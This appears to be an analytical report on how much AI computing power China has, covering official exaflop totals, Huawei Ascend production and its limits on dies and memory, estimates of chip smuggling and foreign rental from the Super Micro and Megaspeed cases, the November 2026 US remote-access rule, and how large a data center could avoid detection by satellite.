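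| End of | Official total (exaflops) | H100e if 16-bit | H100e if 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 788 | 0.80 million | 0.40 million |
| December 2025 | 1,590 | 1.61 million | 0.80 million |
| March 2026 | 1,882 | 1.90 million | 0.95 million |
| June 2026 | 2,185 or 2,400 | 2.21 or 2.43 million | 1.10 or 1.21 million |
| September 2026 | 2,592 | 2.62 million | 1.31 million |

At 16 bits, the Chinese government's December 2025 total is about 12% below Zakaria's 1.82 million for chips inside China. The official total presumably excludes chips abroad, and operators may not report the ones they smuggled. Zakaria's legal imports and domestic chips come to 1.37 million, so the official total lies between the counts with and without smuggled chips. It supports the supply count better than Corvino's estimate does, because it doesn't depend on a freely chosen utilisation rate.

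The official series also has problems. It shows the total doubling in the second half of 2025, an increase of about 811,000 H100e at 16 bits. Huawei's shipments for all of 2025 come to only about 550,000 H100e by ChinaTalk's conversion rates. Tao cites a forecast by IDC, a market research firm, of 1,037 exaflops by the end of that year, a third less than the official figure. Imports, other chipmakers and older chips that operators had only just installed could explain the jump. A change in what officials count could also explain it, since the June figure came from the industry ministry and the December figure from the data administration.

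Officials have also given two totals for the same date. The industry ministry reported 2,185 exaflops at the end of June 2026. The head of the National Institute of Data Development put the total at 2.4 million petaflops, or 2,400 exaflops, according to Internet Info Agency (2026). The 10% difference is small compared with the uncertainty about number formats.

Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing expected to top 90 pct of total computing capacity* (2026) reports the latest total, 2,592 exaflops at the end of September, but does not give the number format behind it. The format matters more as Huawei's new Ascend 950 comes into use, because the chip can do 1 petaflop with 8-bit numbers and 2 with 4-bit ones. If some operators report the highest speed on the data sheet, the national total will rise faster than the country's actual capacity.

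Xinhua also reports that China has 52 facilities with more than 10,000 AI chips each, which means they hold more than 520,000 chips together. Epoch AI's public directory lists only a handful of Chinese sites. The ministry gave the same number of facilities for June, although the total rose by 19% in those three months. Either the growth took place at existing and smaller sites or nobody updated the count.

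An exaflop total can be misleading, as a comparison with the supercomputer rankings shows. The Star's *China's dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026) reports that the March total was more than 6,000 times the Chinese computing power on the TOP500 list, but cautions that the two aren't directly comparable. The official total is the sum of AI chips' theoretical speeds, whereas the TOP500 records measured speeds on far more precise, 64-bit calculations and lists few of China's machines. In June, one new entry, LineShine, cut the ratio to under 1,000.

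### Taiwanese dies in Huawei's chips

Analysts estimate how many chips Huawei can make by looking for the part that will run out first. The two most important parts are logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculations, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the dies and supply them with data. A 910B uses one logic die and a 910C uses two.

Specialists can open a finished chip to find out who made the die inside. TechInsights, a Canadian research firm, opened one of Huawei's Ascend processors and found that the die came from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that also makes Nvidia's chips. Earlier reports had credited SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer. American export controls bar TSMC from making such chips for Huawei. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC halts Ascend 910B shipments* reports that TSMC then stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese company that had ordered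 a very similar chip. Sophgo denied any link to Huawei.

TechPowerUp quotes SemiAnalysis as saying that the US government, TechInsights and others later acquired 910Bs and 910Cs, all of which contained TSMC dies. SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei bought about $500 million of wafers through Sophgo. In October 2025, TechInsights reported finding TSMC dies in several 910Cs, along with memory from South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix, according to Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025).

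A teardown shows where a part came from, but analysts have relied on officials and industry sources for how many Huawei has. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, reported in 2025 that government officials said Huawei had more than 2 million TSMC dies. Asia Business Daily's *Chinese Huawei Secures 2 Million TSMC AI Chips Through Paper Company* identifies the officials as Taiwanese and notes that 2 million dies would be enough for 1 million 910Cs. Wccftech's *China’s Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions* reports that CSIS estimated about 750,000 finished chips, which implies that a quarter would fail during assembly.

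*Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) raised the estimate of TSMC dies to more than 2.9 million. That may be enough for every Ascend chip in ChinaTalk's count. The 600,000 910Bs and 650,000 910Cs contain 1.9 million dies, and if a quarter of all chips failed during assembly, Huawei would have needed about 2.5 million.

Huawei may have used dies from SMIC as well as TSMC, and Patel and colleagues believe it did. But the calculation shows that most of what ChinaTalk counts as domestic compute could contain Taiwanese silicon. This doesn't change how much compute China has, but it makes the chips already in service poor evidence of how many China can make on its own.

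### Factory capacity and defects

Once the foreign dies run out, Huawei depends mainly on SMIC. Analysts can estimate its output with a simple formula:

chips per month = wafers per month × dies per wafer × share of dies that work ÷ dies per chip

A 910C die covers about 665 square millimetres, so a standard 300-millimetre wafer holds about 80. The share that works is a trade secret, and it falls quickly as dies get larger, because a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. In an example from Epoch AI, if 70% of Huawei's 137-square-millimetre phone chips worked, the same density of defects would leave only about 18% of 910C dies working.

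At that rate, 10,000 wafers a month would produce about 140,000 good dies, enough for 70,000 910Cs a month or about 850,000 a year before assembly losses. If 36% of the dies worked, output would double. An analyst who knew exactly how many wafers SMIC used could therefore still be wrong by a factor of two.

Patel and colleagues estimated that SMIC could process 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026, although phone processors also use that capacity. They concluded that SMIC could make dies for far more Ascend chips than Huawei was producing, and that memory would limit production.

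### Memory supply

In December 2024 the United States announced controls on advanced HBM. Patel and colleagues estimate that China had obtained 13 million stacks by then or soon after, 11.4 million of them directly from Samsung. Samsung shipped 7 million in the month between the announcement and the compliance deadline. A 910C uses eight stacks, so 13 million would be enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs.

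Epoch AI calculated how much of this stockpile was left at the start of 2026. It assumed that Huawei got 80% of the stacks, or 10.4 million. It then subtracted the memory in about 300,000 910Bs, which use four stacks each, and 610,000 910Cs, and assumed that 20% of chips failed during assembly:

Stacks used = (300,000 × 4 + 610,000 × 8) ÷ 0.8 = 7.6 million

That leaves 2.8 million stacks, enough for 280,000 finished 910Cs after the same assembly losses. Epoch AI added 150,000 more because it assumed that some of the 2025 chips used smuggled memory, which left more of the stockpile unused. It calls its smuggling estimate highly speculative. It derived the estimate from unexplained increases in the revenue of two Samsung distributors, assuming a memory price of $15 per gigabyte.

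For 2026, Epoch AI matched each type of chip to a memory source:

| Chip | Number in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | A slower type that isn't HBM |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM from the stockpile or smuggling |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

The total for 2026 is 1.5 million chips, up from 800,000 in 2025. Computing power grows by less because a 950 has only half the peak speed of an H100 and is slower than a 910C. Epoch AI estimates the 2026 output at 880,000 H100e, about 60% more than the roughly 550,000 for 2025. Nvidia's 2026 output is about 23 million H100e.

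### Disagreements about production

Estimates of Huawei's output in 2025 once differed by a factor of four. McGuire reports that the US Commerce Department said in June 2025 that China would make 200,000 AI chips that year, while people familiar with Huawei's plans expected 300,000 to 400,000. McGuire also attributes an estimate of 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips to SemiAnalysis. But Patel and colleagues of SemiAnalysis forecast 805,000 for 2025 in their September article. They estimated that China could make 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs in 2026 using only Chinese memory, so McGuire may have used an earlier estimate or confused the two years.

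Later figures for Huawei's 2025 shipments are close to 800,000. IDC's is about 812,000, according to The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*. The Commerce Department's figure looks much too low as an estimate of shipments, but it may have been closer to the number of chips with Chinese-made dies, if most of the chips shipped used dies from TSMC.

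Analysts agree less about the rest of the market. IDC counted about 4 million AI chips shipped in China in 2025, including 2.2 million from Nvidia and 1.65 million from Chinese companies. The 2.2 million Nvidia chips in that one year exceed the 1.9 million that ChinaTalk counts as legal purchases since 2020. Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market* gives IDC's figure for AMD as about 160,000, five times as many as ChinaTalk counts of AMD's latest model for China. IDC may include weaker models that ChinaTalk ignored, which would add much less to a total in H100e than to a count of chips.

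The forecasts for 2026 also differ. DIGITIMES's *Government policies drive China's chip autonomy* forecasts that Chinese companies will ship 2.123 million high-end AI chips, 136% more than in 2025. This implies about 900,000 for 2025, little more than half of IDC's figure, so DIGITIMES must be using a narrower definition. DIGITIMES attributes more than half of the 2026 total to Huawei, or at least 1.06 million chips. Epoch AI's figure for Huawei is 1.5 million, which matches what the company expected to ship, according to the *Wall Street Journal*.

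Patel and colleagues predicted in 2025 that Huawei would make fewer than a million chips in 2026 unless it got more foreign HBM. They considered slower memory unsuitable for leading models, but half of the chips in Epoch AI's estimate use it. If Epoch AI is right, Huawei got around part of the memory shortage by making a less versatile chip.

The 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM are among the most doubtful in Epoch AI's estimate. Wccftech's *China’s Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* reported that CXMT, China's largest memory maker, had planned to launch an advanced type of HBM in the first half of 2026 but ran into production problems and hadn't yet placed orders for mass production. In late November, Downing (2026) reported in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* that no Chinese maker had HBM in volume yet, and that Huawei was shipping its own HBM without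 naming the source. If Huawei made none of those 240,000 chips, its estimated output for the year would be about 1.26 million chips, or 760,000 H100e.

Huawei could also have a supplier that outsiders don't know about. But *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that the company admitted in September that supply couldn't keep up with demand. That makes a large hidden surplus of chips unlikely.

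### Totals since spring 2026

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), published at the end of April, estimates that smuggled chips came to 660,000 H100e by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the total inside China. That implies a total of about 2 million H100e, compared with ChinaTalk's 1.82 million. Almost all of the difference comes from Epoch AI's higher smuggling estimate. The two sources agree on the other chips, but this does little to confirm the figures, because ChinaTalk's numbers for Huawei and most of the legal imports come from Epoch AI.

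China has added many chips since then. If Huawei made three quarters of its 2026 output by the end of September, that output would add about 660,000 H100e to ChinaTalk's 1.82 million, for a total of about 2.5 million inside China. The official total for the same date is 2.6 million H100e at 16-bit precision. Other Chinese chipmakers and new imports could easily account for the difference, though some of Huawei's newest chips were probably not yet in service.

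No newer public count seems to include rented chips. If Chinese companies still rent about as much as Zakaria estimated, their total was around 3.5 million H100e by the end of September, so the widely quoted 2.8 million is probably out of date.

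## How much computing does China obtain through smuggling and foreign rental?

ChinaTalk's central estimates are that Chinese companies had obtained about 450,000 H100 equivalents (H100e) of smuggled chips by the end of 2025 and were renting about another million H100e abroad. These two sources make up just over half of ChinaTalk's national total. The smuggling estimate could be too low by a factor of three, and the rental estimate could be off by nearly a factor of two in either direction.

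Diversion is the movement of export-controlled chips to a buyer or country that is not allowed to have them. It is a crime under American law, so the people involved have reason to falsify the records that an analyst would use. Remote access means using chips in another country over a network. Until November 2026 it was mostly legal, but nobody had to report it. ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud providers what share of their computing serves companies headquartered in China, and none would say.

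Much of the public evidence on smuggling and foreign rental has come from two overlapping criminal investigations. Satellite images help little because they don't show which chips are in a building or who rents them.

### The Super Micro case

In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to Super Micro Computer, a Californian server maker, with conspiring to divert servers containing Nvidia chips to China. The US Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* names them as Yih-Shyan Liaw, who co-founded the company and sat on its board; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in Taiwan; and Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor.

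Prosecutors allege that the men sent servers through Taiwan and Southeast Asia, repackaged them and shipped them on to China with false documents, according to the trade publication Converge Digest. They also allegedly used thousands of "dummy" servers, which American inspectors would find in place of the real ones after those had left for China, according to the Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026). If the allegation is true, even a visit to the site wasn't enough to establish where the chips were, because an inspector who only counted servers would have found the right number.

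It is less clear how much equipment reached China. Fox News reported that the defendants allegedly diverted $2.5 billion worth of servers. Converge Digest says the $2.5 billion was the value of purchases made in 2024 and 2025, and that prosecutors allege about $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. Smuggling estimates based on this case could therefore differ by a factor of five, depending on which figure they use.

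On December 8, 2026, prosecutors added a fourth man to the case, Shuwei Shao, who runs a Chinese electronics company. The US Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) alleges that the conspirators acted partly on behalf of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, and its customers. Shao allegedly paid for servers, arranged their shipment to China and used his own companies to hide who the servers were for. Prosecutors also allege that one of those companies develops components for Chinese missile and radar systems.

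Most of these allegations have not been tested in court. Sun pleaded guilty in October, Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is awaiting trial, and Chang and Shao are fugitives, according to The Straits Times' *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with S’pore-based Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology* (2026). Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro or Megaspeed. Super Micro blamed "three rogue individuals" and said it had refused to deal with Megaspeed since February 2025. Megaspeed has said its business is lawful.

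Other alleged schemes are much smaller. The US Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* describes an attempt to buy millions of dollars' worth of chips from a Californian company and send them to China through Thailand. Hundreds of schemes that size would add up to less than the one at Super Micro, so an estimate of the total depends mainly on how many very large schemes nobody has found.

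### Megaspeed's contracts

Megaspeed provides computing power to Chinese companies from data centers in Southeast Asia, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Prosecutors now allege that it was also a route for diversion, which would make it part of both the rental and smuggling channels.

American rules created the demand for such a company. Since November 2023, companies headquartered in China have needed a license to obtain advanced American chips. In May 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, confirmed that this requirement also applies to their subsidiaries in other countries (*BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5*, 2026). Alibaba's subsidiary in Singapore, Apex Enterprise Solutions, therefore needed a license to buy these chips, but it could rent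 them from Megaspeed without one.

Reuters obtained internal Megaspeed records with 110 entries from 2024 and 2025, totaling about $13.3 billion. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026), which carries the Reuters report, warns that this total includes deposits, loans, amendments and overlapping transactions, so it does not measure sales. The individual entries are more useful because several of the numbers match.

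In July 2025, for example, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary ordered 249 "computing modules" with Nvidia's GB300 chips for $804 million, plus $136 million of components. At that price, each module is almost certainly a rack of 72 chips. Nvidia's specifications put such a rack at 180 petaflops of 16-bit computing:

249 × 180 = 44,820 petaflops

A $1.1 billion supplementary agreement with Apex covers exactly 44,820 petaflops of additional capacity. Similarly, Megaspeed ordered 2,248 H200 servers, and another agreement with Apex covers 2,248 modules. It looks very much as though Megaspeed ordered both batches to rent them to Alibaba.

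The records also list two refundable deposits from Apex, $2.12 billion for 615 modules and $1.52 billion for 440 systems with Blackwell chips. Both deposits come to about $3.45 million per unit, close to the $3.8 million that Megaspeed agreed to pay for each GB300 rack with its components. Alibaba may therefore have financed most of the hardware it was renting. If all 1,055 units are racks of this kind, they contain about 190,000 H100e, more than twice Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei's campus at Horinger. But both entries amend an existing agreement, so one may partly replace the other.

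None of this shows where the machines are. Reuters couldn't establish which transactions went ahead, who used the equipment or whether anyone had the necessary licenses. InternetUA's *Чипи Nvidia на $13,3 млрд для клієнтів із Китаю* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the reporting, adds that the documents don't prove that hardware reached China. The largest hardware orders were with Aivres, another Californian supplier, so they are separate from the Super Micro servers in the indictment.

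### What investigators knew about Megaspeed

The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity, according to the official timeline in The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to the company, and in June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. American agents and Singaporean officers inspected Megaspeed that month and interviewed Alice Huang, its chief executive at the time.

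The order for 249 GB300 racks came in July. If Aivres delivered them, Megaspeed got some of Nvidia's best chips from another supplier after Nvidia stopped selling to it. A manufacturer's list is of limited use when its products pass through several other companies before reaching a data center.

Since February 2025, Singapore has been running its own investigation into possible false declarations about server purchases, according to *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal* (Greenwood and Cameron, 2026). Police found insufficient evidence that Alice Huang had committed offences over those declarations, but warned her for knowingly giving inaccurate information that played down her role. The government also barred her from returning. Investigations into Megaspeed and six other people continue.

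Nvidia, which made the chips, may not know much more. Its co-founder, Jensen Huang, resigned as chief executive in November after scrutiny of his ties to Alice Huang. He told Congress in early December that he had seen no evidence that Megaspeed diverted chips to China, and prosecutors announced the new indictment the following week. In the week of his testimony, Nvidia also told the American securities regulator that it would delay its quarterly filing while it examined possible export violations. Outside analysts rely on Nvidia's filings to estimate its legal sales to China, so they will have to wait for that data too.

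Washington blacklisted Megaspeed and Apex only in late November 2026, about two years after the investigation began. Poor information doesn't fully explain the delay. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained that the Commerce Department had been late to restrict exports to Megaspeed, and President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. Alibaba disputes the blacklisting and says Apex never broke American rules.

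### How analysts estimate smuggling

No one can count smuggled chips directly, so analysts use Monte Carlo simulations. They give each uncertain input, such as the size of known schemes, a range of plausible values. A computer then picks a random value from each range, calculates a total, and repeats this many times (200,000 in ChinaTalk's simulation). The middle result is the median, and the spread gives the range.

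| Year | Estimate from | Median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | CNAS | 140,000 chips | 17,500 to 780,000 |
| 2025 | ChinaTalk | 312,000 H100e | 176,000 to 565,000 |

ChinaTalk takes the 2024 figure from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) and treats each chip as one H100e. This is reasonable because smugglers prefer the best chips, which in 2024 were mostly H100s and H200s, and both have the same peak speed. ChinaTalk expects more smuggling in 2025 because Nvidia's new B200 was about 2.5 times as fast and Chinese companies lost legal access to the H20 that year.

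The top of CNAS's range is 45 times the bottom, while the top of ChinaTalk's is only about three times the bottom, even though ChinaTalk describes its method as similar. It is hard to see what evidence could justify so much more confidence about 2025. Running a simulation 200,000 times makes the arithmetic precise but adds no information about smuggling. ChinaTalk warns readers not to take the results "as gospel".

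The *Financial Times* reported that smugglers brought at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips into China in one quarter of 2025. At the prices in Megaspeed's records, that would buy roughly 33,000 H100e in H100 servers or 48,000 in GB300 racks. A full year at that rate would be 130,000 to 190,000 H100e, about the bottom of ChinaTalk's range. Black-market buyers presumably pay more than Megaspeed did, which would lower this estimate, but smugglers may also have brought in more than the reported minimum.

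### The effect of one criminal case

Before the Super Micro charges, ChinaTalk's median estimate for 2025 was 240,000 H100e. After the charges, ChinaTalk raised the lower limit on smuggling in its simulation, and the median rose 30% to 312,000. The estimate rose because prosecutors described shipments that had already taken place, not because more chips had reached China in the meantime.

The median rose by 72,000 H100e, which is close to the size of the alleged scheme. Megaspeed paid around $244,000 for an H100 server, which normally has eight chips, so $2.5 billion would buy about 10,000 servers, or 82,000 H100e. If the earlier estimate had allowed enough for undiscovered schemes, it would already have covered the Super Micro servers and should have risen much less. The increase suggests that the simulation depends heavily on which cases have been discovered.

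If so, the estimate depends partly on how actively smuggling is prosecuted. It will tend to rise when prosecutors pursue smugglers and stay low when they focus on other cases or when smugglers get better at hiding. A year without new cases therefore does little to lower the upper limit of the estimate, although a single new case can easily raise the lower limit.

The allegations may also change. If only the $510 million of servers in the narrower claim reached China, the scheme accounts for about 17,000 H100e, and ChinaTalk's adjustment was too large. Some of the servers may belong in the 2024 estimate, since the purchases began that year. The December indictment concerns the same $2.5 billion as the March one, so an analyst who added Megaspeed as a new case would count those servers twice.

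ChinaTalk's range for all smuggled chips, 193,500 to 1,345,000 H100e, also comes from adding the lower ends together and the upper ends together. This method is easier to defend here than for the national total, because a large smuggling network that went unnoticed one year probably went unnoticed the next. Epoch AI's later estimate of 660,000 H100e is nearly 50% higher than ChinaTalk's estimate but well within its range.

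### How ChinaTalk estimates rented capacity

ChinaTalk calls its figure for rented chips "the mother of all uncertainties". Zakaria, who made the estimate, began with clusters built abroad for particular Chinese companies. The most important is in Johor, Malaysia, where the American cloud company Oracle provides one for ByteDance. He then added ranges, based on tenders and press reports, for Tencent's and Alibaba's projects in Southeast Asia and for data centers in America, Europe and the rest of Asia. A few projects have narrow ranges because their chip counts are confirmed.

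Zakaria then multiplied the result to account for undiscovered rentals. Almost no evidence supports the choice of multiplier, and it affects the whole total. If it were 1.5, for instance, a third of the estimate would be chips that nobody has found.

The least understood part of the market is the neoclouds, smaller companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. Zakaria had heard many stories of Chinese customers asking them for capacity, but didn't know how many neoclouds had agreed. The Megaspeed records, which became public months later, give some idea of how much one such company can add. Its largest listed hardware orders come to about 97,000 H100e, if Aivres filled them all and the entries don't overlap. That is almost a tenth of the rental estimate, but adding it to the total would be wrong because Zakaria had already included ranges for Alibaba's projects in the region.

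The two channels can also be hard to tell apart. If a company in Malaysia secretly sends its servers to China, an analyst may still count them as rented. China's total doesn't change, but the United States loses its leverage over those chips because neither their owner nor the Malaysian government can cut off access to them any more.

Latency, the delay as data travels between China and a foreign data center, doesn't seem to prevent Chinese companies from using rented chips for large-scale training. Almost all the traffic in a training run stays inside the data center. A developer in Beijing has to send data and instructions to Singapore and get the finished model back, and a delay of a twentieth of a second makes no difference to that. ChinaTalk suggests that latency probably does rule out such training, but a reader disagreed and thought Chinese restrictions on exporting user data were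 a bigger obstacle. The American government evidently believes training abroad is possible, since preventing it is a stated purpose of its new rule.

### The interim rule of November 2026

For years, American export controls did not cover rented computing. BIS issued an opinion in January 2009 that providing computing capacity over a network was not an export, and confirmed it in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A company could therefore rent chips to customers who weren't allowed to buy them.

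That changed on November 19, 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect. An exporter now needs a license if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data center, anywhere in the world, that will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is in one of those countries. The bureau will consider applications case by case.

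Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide for its clients, gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number. For an H100:

1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

The rule therefore applies to any site that provides Chinese companies with more than about 760 H100s, which would draw roughly 1 MW. Operators can't avoid it by spreading a customer's work over several connected sites, because the rule counts data centers that share resources and workloads as a single system. It also applies to chips already abroad. If a data center that bought its chips for other customers starts to serve Chinese ones above the threshold, it needs a license. Sites that were already doing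 so have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get one or "face future export restrictions".

A separate provision requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS considers the risk of diversion higher. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the seller reports the transaction to the government.

Commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos on a social network, are also exempt. This exemption could be large, because ByteDance, which owns TikTok, rents the biggest cluster in ChinaTalk's estimate. To apply it, officials will have to know what the chips are being used for, which is about the hardest thing for an outsider to establish.

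The law firm Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's claims about the legal status of earlier rentals "contestable" and advises companies to consider commenting on the threshold and on how BIS adds sites together. BIS will accept comments until January 19, 2027.

### Checking a chip's location

Neither the rule nor an ordinary inspection gives a continuous record of where chips are. Some senators want the Commerce Department to track AI chips to detect when they reach unauthorised places, according to ABC News. This was still a proposal in mid-November.

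One way to check where a chip is is to measure how long it takes to answer a message. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond. If a trusted server in Singapore sends a message and gets the answer 5 milliseconds later, the signal travelled at most 1,000 km in total, so the chip is within 500 km. Beijing is about 4,500 km from Singapore, so an answer from there would take at least 45 milliseconds. A chip's owner can delay its answers to make it seem farther away, but can't make it seem nearer.

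The chip has to sign its answer with a secret key stored in the hardware, or another machine could answer for it. If the key is secure, the method would defeat the trick that prosecutors describe in the Super Micro case, because a replica server has no key. The method works less well near borders, because a chip in northern Vietnam and one in southern China might answer a server in Hanoi almost equally fast.

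Software for monitoring a fleet of chips could provide more detail. Operators of large data centers already track the temperature, power use and faults of thousands of chips so they can replace failing ones. If the software also sent signed reports to Nvidia, the company could see how many chips were running, roughly where, and how heavily they were being used. If a thousand chips in Malaysia suddenly stopped reporting, that would be a good reason to send an inspector.

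The main weakness of both methods is that a smuggler can keep the chips off the internet. The government then knows only that they have stopped responding, which might also mean that the owner has put them in storage. Owners also have legitimate objections. Monitoring software gives a foreign company a connection into their data centers and might reveal trade secrets, and a government that can require a chip to report its location might later require a way to switch it off. Chinese customers have particular reason to worry about this, but so do companies in any country whose relations with the United States might worsen.

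Location checks would not detect rental. A chip in Johor used only by Alibaba would pass them, because it is where its owner said it would be.

### Whether a ban would hide more than it reveals

Some measures mainly forbid things, and others mainly produce information:

| Measure | What officials could learn | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| License for rental to Chinese companies | Customers and capacity named in applications | Disguised customers, and operators that don't apply |
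| License for the five countries | Who wants to buy chips there | What happens to the chips after delivery |
| Reports on sales to American companies there | Sales that don't need a license | Later changes of customer |
| Inspections | What is in the building that day | Replicas, and chips that move afterwards |
| Location checks | Roughly where each responding chip is | Silent chips, and who is renting the others |

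A license requirement can do both, depending on how officials use it. An operator that expects approval has a reason to apply and name its customers. If BIS rejects nearly everyone, honest operators will stop serving Chinese companies, dishonest ones won't apply, and officials will learn little from either. A January 2026 rule (Federal Register, 2026) gets information from license applicants by requiring them to list the remote users who are in China or seven other places, or whose ultimate parent company is headquartered in one of them. Applicants must also show that the recipient will screen its users.

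ChinaTalk recommends going further and requiring cloud companies to identify their customers, as banks do, whether or not the government restricts the rental. The Biden administration proposed such a "know your customer" rule in January 2024. The November rule is narrower. According to ABC News, it now requires overseas data centers that serve companies in China and the other listed countries to identify their end users.

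A ban could replace rentals that outsiders can partly see with arrangements they can't. While renting was legal, Alibaba could sign contracts in the name of a subsidiary it openly owned, and journalists could later match those contracts to orders for servers. A company that expects to be refused might use a front company that no one connects with China. It might also turn to smuggled chips, which are harder to count than rented ones and which the United States cannot cut off.

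This would be harder to do at large scale. To keep a million H100e of rentals below the threshold, Chinese companies would need more than 1,300 separate, unconnected sites, and they couldn't train a large model on chips scattered across them. A landlord with a 100 MW campus also needs a steady supply of American chips, and risks losing it if BIS discovers a hidden Chinese tenant. The rule will probably reduce large rentals, but it will also make the remaining ones harder to find. A fall in the rentals that analysts can see after February 2027 will therefore be weak evidence that Chinese companies are using less foreign computing.

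## How large a data center could stay hidden?

Satellites can probably find most data centers that use more than about 10 MW if nobody has tried to hide them. Below that, the smaller a data center is, the more it looks like a hospital, warehouse or office. If a government does try to hide a site, Koopmanschap and Barten think outsiders can't rule out one with the computing power of 10,000 to 100,000 H100 equivalents, although they consider the upper end difficult to conceal. For comparison, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's campus at Horinger has 81,000.

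A site at the bottom of that range could still do important work. If 10,000 H100s ran at 40% of their peak 8-bit speed, they could do the 10²⁶ calculations needed to train a recent frontier model in about five months:

10²⁶ ÷ (10,000 × 0.4 × 1.979 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 12.6 million seconds

### Outward signs at each size

Koopmanschap and Barten compared four sizes of facility, assuming that 1,000 H100e draw about 1 MW. Cooling equipment is the most useful sign at every size.

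| Size (H100e) | Power | Cooling equipment outside | What else looks similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Large arrays of cooling towers or chillers | Other big data centers, some heavy industry |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Some factories and large campuses |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | A large share of all commercial buildings |

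A data center with 10,000 H100e stands out because it has a row of cooling towers beside a small building. The computers fit into about 2,000 square metres, less than a third of a football pitch, but they need cooling towers that usually serve much larger buildings. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings over 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones.

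Cooling towers are economical only above 5 to 10 MW, so a 1,000 H100e facility normally uses air-cooled chillers, which are long boxes on the roof or on a concrete pad. Central chillers serve about 3% of American commercial buildings, or well over 100,000. A 100 H100e facility fits inside a 12-metre shipping container. Its cooling units resemble those on 43% of American commercial buildings, and nothing else on the outside identifies it as a data center.

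These percentages are American. China has more heavy industry, so cooling towers next to small buildings may be less unusual there.

Electricity records become less useful at about the same rate. A data center's demand hardly changes between day and night, and a utility would notice a steady 10 MW load, but smelters, paper mills and bitcoin mines have similar demand. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate by Pilz and Heim of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. An agency could check every site above 10 MW, but hardly every site above 0.1 MW. The estimate probably missed many Chinese sites. SemiAnalysis has since counted more than 1,000 data centers in China alone, with an average capacity of about 24 MW.

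Scher and Thiergart suggest that thermal images could help, because a working data center may stay within a narrow temperature range all day. That might distinguish it from an office that shuts down at night. The images would be less useful for ruling out a cold-storage warehouse, which also runs around the clock.

The threshold is one of power, so the amount of compute below it depends on the chips. By Epoch AI's figures for known sites, 10 MW of IT power can run the equivalent of about 11,800 H100s using the chips at Colossus 2, but only 4,800 using Huawei's 910Cs or 1,900 using Nvidia's H20s. Except where chips are smuggled, export controls incidentally help observers by keeping China on less efficient chips, which need larger and more visible buildings for the same work.

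### Clymer's classifier

The 10 MW threshold depends heavily on a single classifier, a program that sorts satellite images by whether they show a data center. Joshua Clymer released it in 2025. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it recognised every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that size, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW. One of the two smallest was a university's cluster.

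Four misses are too few to establish much. A classifier that could find half of all small data centers would miss all four one time in sixteen. The sample also had no data centers between 3.2 and 10 MW, so detection might start to fail anywhere in that range.

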